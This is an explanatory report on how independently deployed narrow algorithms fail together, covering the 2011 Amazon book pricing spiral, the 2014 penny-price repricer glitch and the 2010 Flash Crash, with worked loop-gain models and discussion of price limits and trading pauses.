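# When independently deployed algorithms fail together: flash crashes, pricing spirals and what they imply for narrow AI

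## Narrow algorithms, shared environments and how an electronic market works

Computer programs with different owners can fail together even though nobody built them to work together. Each program does one limited job, but they all act on the same market price or web page, and their combined effect is one that none of the owners wanted. The best-documented examples come from financial markets and online shops, where programs set prices and place orders faster than people can follow. Others come from websites and computing infrastructure. The subject belongs to both market regulation and engineering. AI researchers also study it because many AI systems are narrow in the same sense, each doing one bounded job among other people's systems.

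In this report, a narrow algorithm is a program for one bounded task, such as pricing one seller's stock or executing one large order. It can be a one-line rule and need not involve machine learning. Programs are independently deployed when separate owners or teams build and run them without designing for each other's systems. The shared environment is what all the programs read and change, such as a market price, a web page or a database record. Composition is the joining of components into a larger system. Here it happens only through the shared environment; the programs send each other no messages, and their owners may not know of one another. A component guarantee is a property that someone has shown to hold for one program on its own, such as never sending more than a hundred orders a minute.

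*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, lists a heating controller among the simplest kinds of software agent. Suppose an office has a heater that switches on below 22 degrees and an air conditioner, from another maker, that switches on above 20. Each machine passes its tests. The heater never runs in a hot room, and the air conditioner never runs in a cold one. In the same room, the temperature settles somewhere between 20 and 22 degrees, and the two machines run against each other all day. An engineer who inspects the heater will find no fault in it. The electricity is wasted because the two machines act on a shared environment, the air in the room.

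Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises through the interaction of its components and that nobody can deduce or explain from those components singly. The definition needs qualifying here, because the office's bill and the $23.7 million price that two booksellers' programs put on a book in 2011 are both easy to explain once both settings are known, but each owner sees only one. The same study also includes a simpler observation that matters more here, which is that a system can behave badly even when its parts behave well, and that bad behaviour in one part does not always spoil the whole. For example, a faulty program can be harmless if the programs around it absorb its effects.

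### Loops that damp and loops that amplify

A feedback loop forms when a program's output changes what it, or another program, reads next. The heater on its own forms one. It warms the room, the thermostat reads a higher temperature, and the heater switches off. If an open window then cools the room, the heater switches back on, so the loop damps the disturbance.

If two neighbouring rooms each have their own heater and thermostat, and an electrician swaps the temperature sensors, each thermostat reads the other room. When the right-hand room cools slightly, the left-hand heater comes on. The left-hand room warms, so the right-hand thermostat turns its own heater down, and the right-hand room cools further. The loop amplifies a small difference until one room is stifling and the other is cold. The heaters and thermostats are unchanged and follow the same rule as before, so nobody could tell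 from the thermostat's manual which kind of loop it would end up in.

Engineers call feedback that damps a disturbance negative and feedback that amplifies it positive, whether or not the effect is good. How fast a disturbance grows or dies depends on the loop gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies it. A long enough delay can make even a damping loop swing back and forth. A heater with a slow radiator, for example, overshoots because the thermostat is still reading the temperature from ten minutes ago.

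Most working systems contain both kinds of feedback. Darius and colleagues describe stable systems as ones in which reinforcing and inhibiting signals balance out, and give a nuclear chain reaction as a case where reinforcement acts alone. They also note that feedback is necessary for emergent behaviour but does not guarantee it. Finding a feedback loop in an incident therefore does not fully explain it.

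### The order book

Much of the evidence comes from stock and futures markets, and it is hard to follow without some market vocabulary.

More than half of the world's financial markets run on electronic limit order books, according to a figure from 2009 work cited in *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015). An order book lists all the outstanding offers to buy and sell one asset. As *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) describes it, buy orders (bids) are on one side with the highest price first, and sell orders (asks) are on the other with the lowest price first. The gap between the best bid and the best ask is the spread, and the quantity waiting at each price is the depth. Under the usual rule, price-time priority, the exchange fills the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

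Traders add to this list or take from it. A limit order names a price and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price yet. A market order names no price and trades at once with whatever is waiting. *Understanding Order Types* (2026), an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, explains that a limit order protects the price but may never trade, while a market order will generally trade immediately but at a price that nobody guarantees. These are simple examples of component guarantees, since whether a limit order trades and what price a market order gets both depend on other traders.

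Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price much. For example, suppose the bids for a share are those in the first two columns below, and someone sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares.

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Sold at this price | Sold here if the $9.90 buyer has cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| $9.99 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| $9.90 | 500 | 500 | – |
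| $9.50 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| $9.00 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With the book full, the order uses up the top three bids, and the best bid falls 5% to $9.50. If the buyer at $9.90 cancels just before the order arrives, the same order lowers the best bid by 10%, to $9.00. The seller's program does the same thing in both cases. Buyers can cancel instantly without trading, so liquidity that was there when a program was tested may be gone when it runs.

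A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Owners use it to limit their losses. When the price reaches the trigger, the instruction turns into a market order, and the SEC warns that the price the owner then gets can differ a good deal from the trigger. Suppose that another investor in the example has a stop-loss on 500 shares at $9.60. With the full book, the last trade takes place at $9.90 and the order stays asleep. With the thinner book, the last trade is at $9.50, the stop-loss wakes up, and 500 more shares go at $9.00, where they may set off the next investor's order. (Trading venues differ here. Some trigger on the last sale and others on the quoted price, and on the second rule the stop-loss would have gone off in both versions.)

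The *Futures Glossary* of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has an entry for such chains, in which stop-loss orders trigger further stop-loss orders. This can lead to a very large price move if no safety mechanism intervenes. Stop-loss orders are among the simplest narrow algorithms, yet together they can form an amplifying loop even when each one works as its owner was told it would.

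### Who keeps the book full

Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers trade with both. A market maker quotes a price to buy and a slightly higher price to sell, and earns the difference. In the CFTC's strict sense of the term, a market maker must also buy when there are too many sellers and sell when there are too many buyers. This dampens price swings, up to a point. Holding a falling asset is risky, and once market makers have as much of it as they can bear, they will buy more only at a much lower price.

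In many electronic markets, however, firms with no such obligation do most of this work. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less and hold small positions briefly. Many of them rent space for their servers next to the exchange's own machines to reduce transmission time. The SEC (2010) described trading speeds going from seconds to milliseconds to microseconds. In *The Flash Crash*, the economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted the accounts in one large US futures market. They first picked out those that built up no large position in either direction and kept returning to their usual holdings. They then split this group by share of trading, calling the much more active accounts high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Neither group had any duty to keep trading in that market, so its liquidity on an ordinary day depended on participants'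 habits and was not guaranteed.

The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality and liquidity under normal conditions, though some types of it may make periods of stress worse. A series of failures can make these markets look less reliable than they usually are, because uneventful days don't lead to inquiry reports.

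### Several markets for the same thing

A future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date at a price fixed now. An index future is based on a stock index, a number that tracks the prices of many shares. The most important one for this report is the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, so it was worth about $50,000 in May 2010, when the index was a little above 1,000. At expiry the parties settle in cash rather than shares. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that all E-mini trading takes place in a single order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. They cite earlier research which found that the E-mini contributed more than any other US stock-index product to setting the level of the market.

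An investor can also buy the index through an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which holds a basket of assets and whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. The price of those shares can drift from the value of the basket. Certain large dealers can exchange big blocks of fund shares, such as 50,000 at a time, for the underlying assets and back, and their trading normally brings the two prices back together, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on ETFs.

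That trading is a form of arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and simultaneously selling its equivalent where it is expensive. Arbitrageurs connect the E-mini, the ETFs, the 500 separate shares and the many venues on which a single share trades. Arbitrage is a damping loop for the gap between two prices, but it also carries price movements from one market to the next. If a large sale pushes the E-mini down, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell the ETF or the shares, which puts downward pressure on prices in a market where the original seller placed no order.

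In a short sale, a trader borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return. In an example from the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on short sales (2026), an investor who sells short at $60 gains $20 if the price falls to $40 and loses $20 if it rises to $80. The potential loss has no limit because the price can keep rising. Short sellers often protect themselves with stop orders that buy when the price rises, so a cascade can push prices up as well as down.

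Two kinds of safeguard operate outside the trading programs. A hard limit is a cap on orders, positions or losses that the program making the trading decisions cannot override. A trading pause, or circuit breaker, is an automatic halt or price band that an exchange imposes when prices move too far. The CFTC traces the name to a presidential task force that reported in January 1988 on the crash of October 1987. The Chicago exchange has a version designed for stop-loss cascades. It suspends trading in a contract for between 5 and 20 seconds, during which traders can enter, change or cancel orders but nothing executes, and then reopens with an auction. The pause interrupts the chain of sales triggering further sales and gives buyers a few seconds to return.

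### Three questions for every case

*Did each component do what it was built to do?* The answer depends on the program's specification, not on what its owner wished afterwards. A program instructed to sell regardless of price has worked if it does so, however unwise the instructions. If a component did not follow its specification, as with the faulty order router that ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, the case is mainly one of malfunction and is weak evidence about how working programs fail together.

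*Did the harm need the interaction?* One test is whether harm of a similar size would still have followed if the program had stayed the same but the other programs had been replaced by participants who do not react to it. Having someone on the other side of the trade is not enough to count as interaction, since that is true of every market loss. The answer is often a matter of degree, because one program begins the trouble and others enlarge it. Interaction also includes correlated behaviour, in which separate programs act alike at the same moment because they share models, data or rules. This can empty an order book even if none of the programs is responding to another in particular.

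*What stopped it?* It may have been a person who noticed, a hard limit, a trading pause, a damping loop that finally took hold, or an owner who ran out of money. The answer shows whether protection came from inside one of the programs or from their environment, and how far the failure had gone by then.

These answers bear on a common and plausible hope about narrow AI, that a world of many bounded systems will be safe because each system is safe. If the recorded failures were malfunctions, that hope is still reasonable, and the remedy is to test every program more thoroughly. If the programs worked and the harm occurred only because they interacted, more testing of each program alone would have found nothing to repair.

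Some guarantees about individual programs still hold when the programs run together. Ten programs that can each sell at most 100 contracts cannot sell more than 1,000 between them. But if each owner has shown in tests that their program's selling moves the price by less than 1%, that result depends on the order book being as full as it was on the day of the test, and the other nine programs may have just emptied it.

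## Two booksellers' pricing programs and a $23.7 million book (2011)

Two sellers pricing the same book on Amazon created a much simpler amplifying loop than any in the stock market, with each applying a single multiplication. The biologist Michael Eisen described it on his blog in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A member of his laboratory had gone to Amazon for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology from 1992. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54. Of the two new copies, the cheaper cost $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping, and the other cost $2,198,177.95 (Nanopolitan, *Internet Meme of the Day*, 2011).

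Eisen took it for a joke until he reloaded the page the next day. Both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of each other. By the end of that day the more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57. He kept watching and saw that once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Prices peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. On 19 April profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon dropped to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much.

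Eisen could only guess at the reasons for the two rules. He supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to undercut other sellers slightly. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him more, since a seller who always charges more than a visible rival should get no orders. Perhaps some buyers would pay extra for a seller with a long record of good feedback. (The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* counted over 128,000 ratings for bordeebook and over 8,000 for profnath.) His preferred explanation was that bordeebook didn't have the book and would buy profnath's copy to fill any order, so its price had to cover that purchase. A reader commenting under Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* points out that bookshops have sold titles they don't stock for decades, through wholesalers' catalogues.

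### The loop gain

The multipliers are on firmer ground than the motives, because they reproduce the prices Eisen saw. Write P for profnath's price and B for bordeebook's. Each round has two steps:

P = 0.9983 × old B

new B = 1.270589 × P

Together, the two rules give new B = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × old B, or about 1.2684 × old B, where 1.2684 is the loop gain. After n rounds, bordeebook's price is its starting price times 1.2684 to the power n. Starting from $2,198,177.95, they give the following prices.

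| Round | profnath moves to | bordeebook moves to | What Eisen saw for bordeebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 5 | $5,680,526 | $7,217,614 | – |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

The calculated price for round ten is about $40 too high, which rounding in the multipliers can easily explain. Ten rounds also fit the dates. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) relays CNN's account that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April.

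At this rate the price doubles about every three rounds, so the spiral had probably been running for some time when Eisen's laboratory found it. If bordeebook's price had started near $100, it would have needed 42 rounds, or six weeks at one a day, to reach $2.2 million. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* points out that checking prices only once a day kept the loop slow. From the reset price of $134.97, the same two rules would take 51 rounds to pass the old peak, or about seven weeks at one a day. A contributor to *Super fast repricing AND prices higher?*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, wrote that most repricing tools update every two to five minutes. At that pace, 51 rounds would take roughly two to four hours.

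Two multiplying rules can produce three kinds of behaviour, depending on whether their product is below, at or above one:

- **Below one, the price shrinks towards zero.** If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the gain would have been 0.9966, and a $100 book would have cost $96.65 after ten rounds.
- **At exactly one, the price stays wherever it happens to be.** Nothing pulls it back after a disturbance, so a typing error by either seller would become the new price.
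- **Above one, the price grows without limit.** Against profnath's 0.9983, any markup of more than 0.17% is enough. To hold a rival with a 27% markup in check, profnath would have had to undercut it by more than 21%.

Some pricing rules subtract a fixed amount instead of multiplying. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report in which sellers set rules such as staying $1 below a rival. Two programs with that rule have a gain of one, but each round also takes $2 off the price, so a $40 book reaches zero in twenty rounds. The gain only describes what happens to a disturbance, so a loop with a harmless gain can still drift to an absurd price.

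### Why a test of either program would have passed

Neither rule looks dangerous on its own, because each program settles on a single price if its rival's price stays fixed. With the rival at $100, profnath's program settles at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. An owner who tested a program against a year of the rival's real prices would still have missed the problem, because recorded prices don't react to the program's changes. To find it, the owner needed a test rival that adjusted its own price in response.

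Both programs also kept doing what their owners seem to have wanted. Profnath's new copy stayed cheaper than bordeebook's throughout the climb, even at $18.7 million. Bordeebook's price was 27% above profnath's after each of its own updates, though the two were almost equal for a few hours each day after profnath updated. A guarantee about one program, such as "always cheaper than the rival", therefore held throughout but did not limit the price. The harm depended entirely on the interaction, since a fixed price on either side would have ended the climb within one round. The harm was also slight, as Eisen mentions no buyer at these prices and anyone who wanted to read the book could get a used copy for $35.54.

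Eisen assumed that somebody eventually noticed the price, and Anderson says it was profnath. Profnath's price cut did not in itself change the pricing rules, and bordeebook's program lowered its price in response. By 23 April, Anderson found that the price had risen again to $237.19. The Daily Parker's *Amazon's $24m book* (2011) reported that on the same date bordeebook was charging $977 and profnath was apparently gone. Neither price matches the old multipliers, which would have raised bordeebook's price from $134.97 to $171, then $217, then $275, so at least one seller had probably changed something by then.

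It is hard to know how common such spirals are. Eisen thought he could not have found the only one. Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (December 2022) reported a book on Amazon at $33,634.25 that another site had for $17.76. The Amazon price had changed by the next day. The post suggests a runaway pricing program and money laundering as possible explanations. Fortune (2020) lists competing algorithms as one of four likely reasons for strange prices online. Some sellers put an extra digit in front of the price of an out-of-stock item so that nobody orders it. A single odd price is therefore weak evidence of a spiral, but Eisen's case is convincing because he collected a series of prices and repeatedly found the same two ratios.

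### Floors, ceilings and costs

Eisen remarked that the programs had no built-in "sanity check" on their prices. The simplest check is a price ceiling, which stops the climb without changing the gain. If profnath's program could never set a price above $200, it would reach that ceiling in the third round after the reset, and bordeebook's program would stop at $254.12. A ceiling on one program would therefore limit both prices, but they would stay near the top of the range until a person looked at them.

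A price floor can't stop prices from climbing, but it can stop them from falling. If two programs both use profnath's rule, a $20 floor on one keeps the other at $19.97. Some sellers also use a timer. A contributor to the forum thread describes a program that raises its price to the maximum at a set hour, lowers it in steps to the minimum, and later raises it again.

A cost-based term can change the gain. Suppose bordeebook's program had averaged 1.270589 times profnath's price with a fixed $50 based on what the book cost to acquire. Halving the weight on the rival's price halves the gain, to 0.634. Bordeebook's price then settles at about $68 wherever it starts, with each round closing more than a third of the remaining gap. Any weight on the rival's price below 79% would have stopped the runaway. Adding $5 for packing to the old rule would not have stopped it, because the gain would still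 have been 1.2684.

However, the cost has to be independent of either program's prices. If Eisen's guess about bordeebook is right, its program already based its prices on cost, but that cost was profnath's price.

### Prices at one penny

Pricing programs can also push prices far too low. On Friday 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 pm, thousands of items on Amazon's UK site went on sale for as little as a penny. Their sellers all used RepricerExpress, a tool that automatically adjusts prices to keep them competitive. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that one of them, the video games retailer Go2Games, had shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods for £146.59. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* cited an estimate from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress, that the glitch affected about 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million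 items.

Fortune (2014) described the fault as a "self-reinforcing loop", which would make it the booksellers' spiral in reverse. The article gives no evidence for this, and most of what is known suggests a plain bug:

- RepricerExpress told its clients that evening that the problem was "an issue with our software".
- The program should never have priced anything below the minimum its seller had chosen, as Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* explains. A price war between working programs would have stopped at those minimums.
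- A price war in penny steps is also too slow. Going from £20 to 1p takes 1,999 cuts, and two programs that each made one every two minutes would need about 33 hours.

A close precedent occurred in July 2012, when a rival tool called Appeagle cut some of its clients' prices to one cent for about 15 minutes. Its marketing chief told Digital Commerce 360 that the company had rushed out an update, which left fewer than 100 clients without properly set minimum and maximum prices. RepricerExpress was still looking for the cause of its own fault two days later, so the diagnosis is uncertain, but its failure belongs with the malfunctions.

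Other automated systems made the loss worse. Amazon cancelled most of the penny orders, but many sellers kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses, which packed and sent goods without anyone checking the price. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reports that sellers generally had to bear the loss on anything already shipped. Because so many separate businesses relied on one company's software, their pricing all failed in the same hour.

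Minimum prices limited the damage from another bug. In April 2018 an update to the tool Informed Repricer stopped it from recognising when a client's offer already held the Buy Box, the prominent position on a product page that sellers compete for, so it kept cutting prices. About 200 users were affected, according to the company's post-mortem, which is preserved in Pingoru's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018), but prices fell only as far as each seller's minimum. The tool checks every new price against the minimum and maximum as the last step before sending it, so an error in the pricing strategy can't skip the check.

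### The limits that marketplaces offer

A marketplace can make the same check from outside the seller's software, which makes it a hard limit. The week before the penny sales, Amazon UK had told sellers that from 14 January 2015 they could no longer opt out of all its pricing-error rules at once. They would have to set a minimum and a maximum price for each product, or Amazon would apply default rules and deactivate any listing whose price looked like a mistake. Sellers can still set both limits, and Amazon takes a listing priced outside them off sale until the seller corrects the price. Amazon also compares prices with those available elsewhere and can deactivate a listing that looks too expensive.

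A reader of ChannelX (2014) expected that entering the limits would take weeks for a business with thousands of listings. According to a help page by Singhal, Amazon's own pricing tool accepts limits for up to 50 products at a time. Two sets of limits can also conflict. The repricing tool Aura has no access to the limits a seller has stored with Amazon, so if Amazon's minimum is higher than Aura's, Aura can send a price below Amazon's minimum, and the seller may lose the listing. Aura therefore advises its users not to store limits with Amazon, but following this advice removes the check that doesn't depend on Aura's software.

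Limits also depend on correct data. In *Possible Pricing Error*, another thread on Amazon's forum, sellers describe a day when Amazon's data feed attached shipping charges to goods that shipped free. Their repricing programs subtracted the supposed charge from the price, apparently to keep the total competitive. One seller's £6 items sold for 67p, and the seller lost £2 to £3 on each of more than 300 sales.

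## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010: how it unfolded

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, almost a year before the booksellers' once-a-day pricing loop, trading programs in Chicago formed a much faster loop whose effects reached most of the US stock market within a quarter of an hour. The main share indices, already over 4% below the previous day's close, fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and then rose almost as quickly. More than 300 shares and funds briefly traded at absurd prices, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000. The indices ended the day down about 3%.

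The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The commissions expressed no view on its conclusions, and economists have since disputed how much each group of traders contributed to the crash. This section follows the report's chronology and gives all times in Eastern time.

### A market already short of buyers

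News of the European debt crisis had unsettled traders since the morning. The cost of insurance against a Greek default rose, and at about 1 pm the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen. Around the same time, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which briefly paused its own trading in any share whose price moved too quickly, began doing so much more often than usual. By 2:30 pm the VIX, an index of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to swing, had risen 22.5% since the opening. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 2.5%.

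Buy orders in the E-mini had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm, a drop of 55%. In SPY, the most heavily traded ETF based on the same index, they fell by 20%, from about $275 million to $220 million. The market was still working, but the next large order was worth $4.1 billion, more than all the buy orders then waiting in the E-mini.

### Selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume

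At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts as a hedge for shares it already owned. Someone who has sold index futures gains roughly what the shares lose when the market falls. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) notes that the SEC and CFTC staffs did not name the seller, though many people had blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. Officials confirmed the name to the New York Times, according to an article excerpted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

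A company with this much to sell can ask a dealer to find buyers for the whole block, have its own traders enter orders by hand, or use an execution algorithm, which splits one large order into many small ones. Waddell & Reed used a common algorithm supplied by Barclays Capital, but set the parameters itself. With those settings, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute. If the whole market had traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, for example, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. The rule did not take into account the price or how long the sale should take.

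On most days this is a sensible rule. Heavy trading usually means there are many buyers, so a seller who keeps to a small share of it shouldn't move the price far. But the rule considers only how many contracts change hands, and that number can rise without any new buyers who want to keep what they buy.

In the previous twelve months, only two selling programs had sold as many E-minis in a single day, and one of them was the company's own. For that earlier sale, the company combined manual orders with several algorithms that took price, time and volume into account, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

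The program seems to have followed its instructions. CME Group, which owns the exchange, published E-mini volumes for every five minutes of the crash in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). If trading was even within the first and last of these periods, the market traded about 770,000 contracts between 2:32 pm and 2:51 pm, when the sale ended. The program sold 75,000, or 9.7% of that. Because it based its sales on the previous minute's volume, its share should have been below target while volume was rising and above target while volume was falling, and it was indeed about 8% before 2:45 pm and 13% afterwards.

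### The programs that bought first

High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries probably bought the first contracts. Their programs make small profits by buying and quickly reselling. The smallest possible price move changes the value of an E-mini contract by $12.50, whereas a 3% fall that afternoon cost anyone holding a contract more than $1,600. The programs therefore have to keep their holdings small, and they sell when those holdings build up.

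High-frequency traders as a group typically held no more than 3,000 to 4,000 contracts in either direction, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs. On 6 May they accumulated about 3,300, and between 2:41 and 2:44 pm they sold about 2,000 of them. Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* explains that they dampened the fall in the first few minutes by buying, then made it worse by selling. They were then competing with the mutual fund's program for the remaining buyers. The combined holdings of high-frequency traders and slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts in the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

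Their small holdings didn't keep them from trading heavily. In those same minutes, from 2:41 to 2:44 pm, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over 33% of the total. (This percentage fits the exchange's own volume figures only if the staffs counted each purchase and each sale separately. A contract that one high-frequency trader sold to another would then have counted twice.)

Arbitrageurs also bought the E-mini, but they sold SPY or baskets of shares at the same time. This carried little risk for them, because if the market fell further, they would lose on the E-mini but gain on what they had sold. Their trades added no net buying across the two markets and only moved the selling from Chicago to the stock exchanges. In the four minutes from 2:41 pm, the E-mini and SPY each fell by about 3%.

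Only traders who wanted to hold the contracts could end the imbalance. The staffs call these traders fundamental buyers, and their counterparts fundamental sellers. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, including about 35,000, worth $1.9 billion, sold by the mutual fund's program. Fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. That was about ten times what they had bought in the same minutes on the three previous days, but the sellers had sold about 15 times their usual amount. Since intermediaries would hold no more than 6,000 of the remaining 30,000, arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders had to buy the rest, and they had no reason to do so unless the price fell.

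### A toy model of the volume loop

The mutual fund's program used the market's volume as an input, and other programs increased that volume when they reacted to its sales. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate when such a loop amplifies, and is not an estimate of what happened.

Suppose the program sells S contracts in one minute, and each of them sets off m contracts of further trading. One high-frequency trader buys a contract from the program and resells it to a second, who resells it to a third. Each resale adds one contract to the volume, but there is still only one contract that needs a lasting buyer. Suppose also that the market trades 15,000 contracts a minute for unrelated reasons, which is close to the average between 2:30 and 2:35 pm. The program's sales in the next minute are then:

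new S = 0.09 × (15,000 + m × old S)

new S = 1,350 + 0.09 × m × old S

The loop gain is 0.09 times m. If it is below one, sales level off. If it is above one, which happens when m exceeds about 11.1, each minute's sales exceed the last by a growing amount. (If the program also counts its own sales as part of the volume, the threshold is 10.1.)

| Further trades per contract sold (m) | Loop gain | Sold in minute 1 | Sold in minute 4 | Sold in minute 8 | 75,000th contract sold in |
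|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 | minute 56 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1,350 | 2,354 | 2,450 | minute 32 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 1,350 | 3,526 | 4,473 | minute 19 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 1,350 | 6,083 | 14,359 | minute 9 |

Even if nobody else had reacted, the 9% rule would have completed the sale in under an hour, whereas the company's earlier sale took more than five. Part of the speed on 6 May therefore came from the settings alone. The table also shows that a gain below one can do harm. When each sale sets off eight further trades, the selling rate settles, but at about three and a half times the rate with no reaction.

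The sale in the third row takes about as long as the real one, but this doesn't mean that m was 8. Other people were also selling heavily, which raised the volume regardless of what the mutual fund did, and the real number of resales must have changed from minute to minute. The records do support the direction of the effect. The exchange's figures show volume rising from 73,880 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 pm to 247,653 in the five from 2:40 pm, and the program sped up as its rule required. Kyle attributes part of this acceleration to the resales between high-frequency traders and thinks it probably increased the temporary fall in the price.

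As with the booksellers' programs, a test on recorded data would have missed this loop, because m is always zero in a recording.

### Fourteen seconds of resales and a five-second pause

By 2:45 pm high-frequency traders could find few buyers except one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in those contracts, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Each program was selling what it had just bought, as it normally did. The CFTC and SEC staffs called this a "hot potato" effect because the firms were rapidly passing the same positions back and forth.

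In those few seconds the E-mini fell a further 1.7%, to its low for the day of 1,056 points. Its order book had fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders left, worth about $58 million and less than 1% of the morning's depth. SPY still had about a quarter of its morning depth. The E-mini's trading volume, the only number the mutual fund's program used to set its speed, was near its highest of the afternoon just when the market could absorb the least.

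The exchange had several hard limits, but most of them could not have stopped the crash. One capped any single E-mini order at 2,000 contracts to catch typing errors, but it did not limit the total across many orders. Another rejected any sell order priced more than 12 points below the last trade. This blocked single orders priced far below the market, but if the price fell in small steps, the limit fell with it. The E-mini lost more than 5%, or over 55 points, from 2:41 pm to its low, and no seller needed to break the 12-point rule for that to happen.

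The exchange's pause for stop-loss cascades, called Stop Logic, was the limit that did take effect. It starts when waiting stop orders would cause trades outside a set range around the current price, six points in either direction for the E-mini. At 2:45:28 pm it halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and SPY followed. By 3:08 pm the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

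CME Group credits the pause with bringing buyers back. It was judging its own safeguard, but the price did turn at exactly that point, and the staffs also report that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds. One recovery can't show what would have happened without the pause, since the low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The staffs suggest that the price had been moving too fast for fundamental buyers and arbitrageurs to be able or willing to respond. If so, even a short pause would help them, and it would also break the chain of resales.

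The pause is very unlikely to have worked by slowing the mutual fund's program. The program calculated its target over a full minute, so five seconds without trades made little difference to it, and it went on selling until about 2:51 pm. It sold about 40,000 contracts after the pause, more than before it and in less than half the time. Under the same rule, its average speed rose from about 2,700 contracts a minute to about 7,000, yet prices climbed because other traders were buying again. This is good evidence that the program's effect on prices depended on how other traders behaved, although it doesn't show which traders mattered most.

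### Why some shares traded for a penny

The fall in the futures market had ended by 2:46 pm, but many individual shares had yet to reach their lowest prices. Trading firms in the stock market had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved beyond a set threshold, until somebody had checked what was happening. This is a good precaution for a single firm, because a program that keeps buying on the strength of a wrong price can ruin its owner, while a firm that stops for a few minutes normally loses very little.

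The people deciding whether to restart had good reasons to hesitate. They couldn't tell at first whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data. Some worried about the size of their positions and losses, or about whether their systems could handle so many orders. Because so many kinds of asset had fallen at once, several also feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. They also worried that the exchanges would later cancel some of the day's trades. If a firm bought a share at a very low price and sold it again, and an exchange then cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold a share it didn't own.

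Some firms came back with wider spreads or smaller orders, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could follow only some of their usual shares. The firms' behaviour was correlated because they had similar precautions and were all reading the same falling prices. According to the summary MarketWatch printed, one participant's withdrawal may not matter much to the whole market, but a liquidity crisis can develop if many leave together. Each firm had tested a pause to protect itself, but the market could run short of buyers if all the firms paused at once.

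Brokers usually send small investors' orders to firms that fill many of them directly. That afternoon, many of those firms began sending most or all of the orders to the public exchanges, which added to the selling there when few buyers were left. Many of the orders were stop-loss orders that the falling prices had triggered.

In some order books, these orders reached stub quotes, which are placeholders far from any realistic price. Exchange rules required market makers to show a price to buy and a price to sell at all times. A market maker who didn't want to trade could satisfy this rule with a bid of a penny and an offer of $100,000, and sometimes the exchange entered such quotes for the firm automatically. Nobody expected them to trade, because in normal conditions the book always contains better prices. Suppose the only serious bids for a share are at $40 and the firms behind them withdraw.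 An investor's market order to sell 100 shares then goes to the next bid, and at a penny a share the investor gets $1. If the serious sellers are gone, a market order to buy can reach the $100,000 offer.

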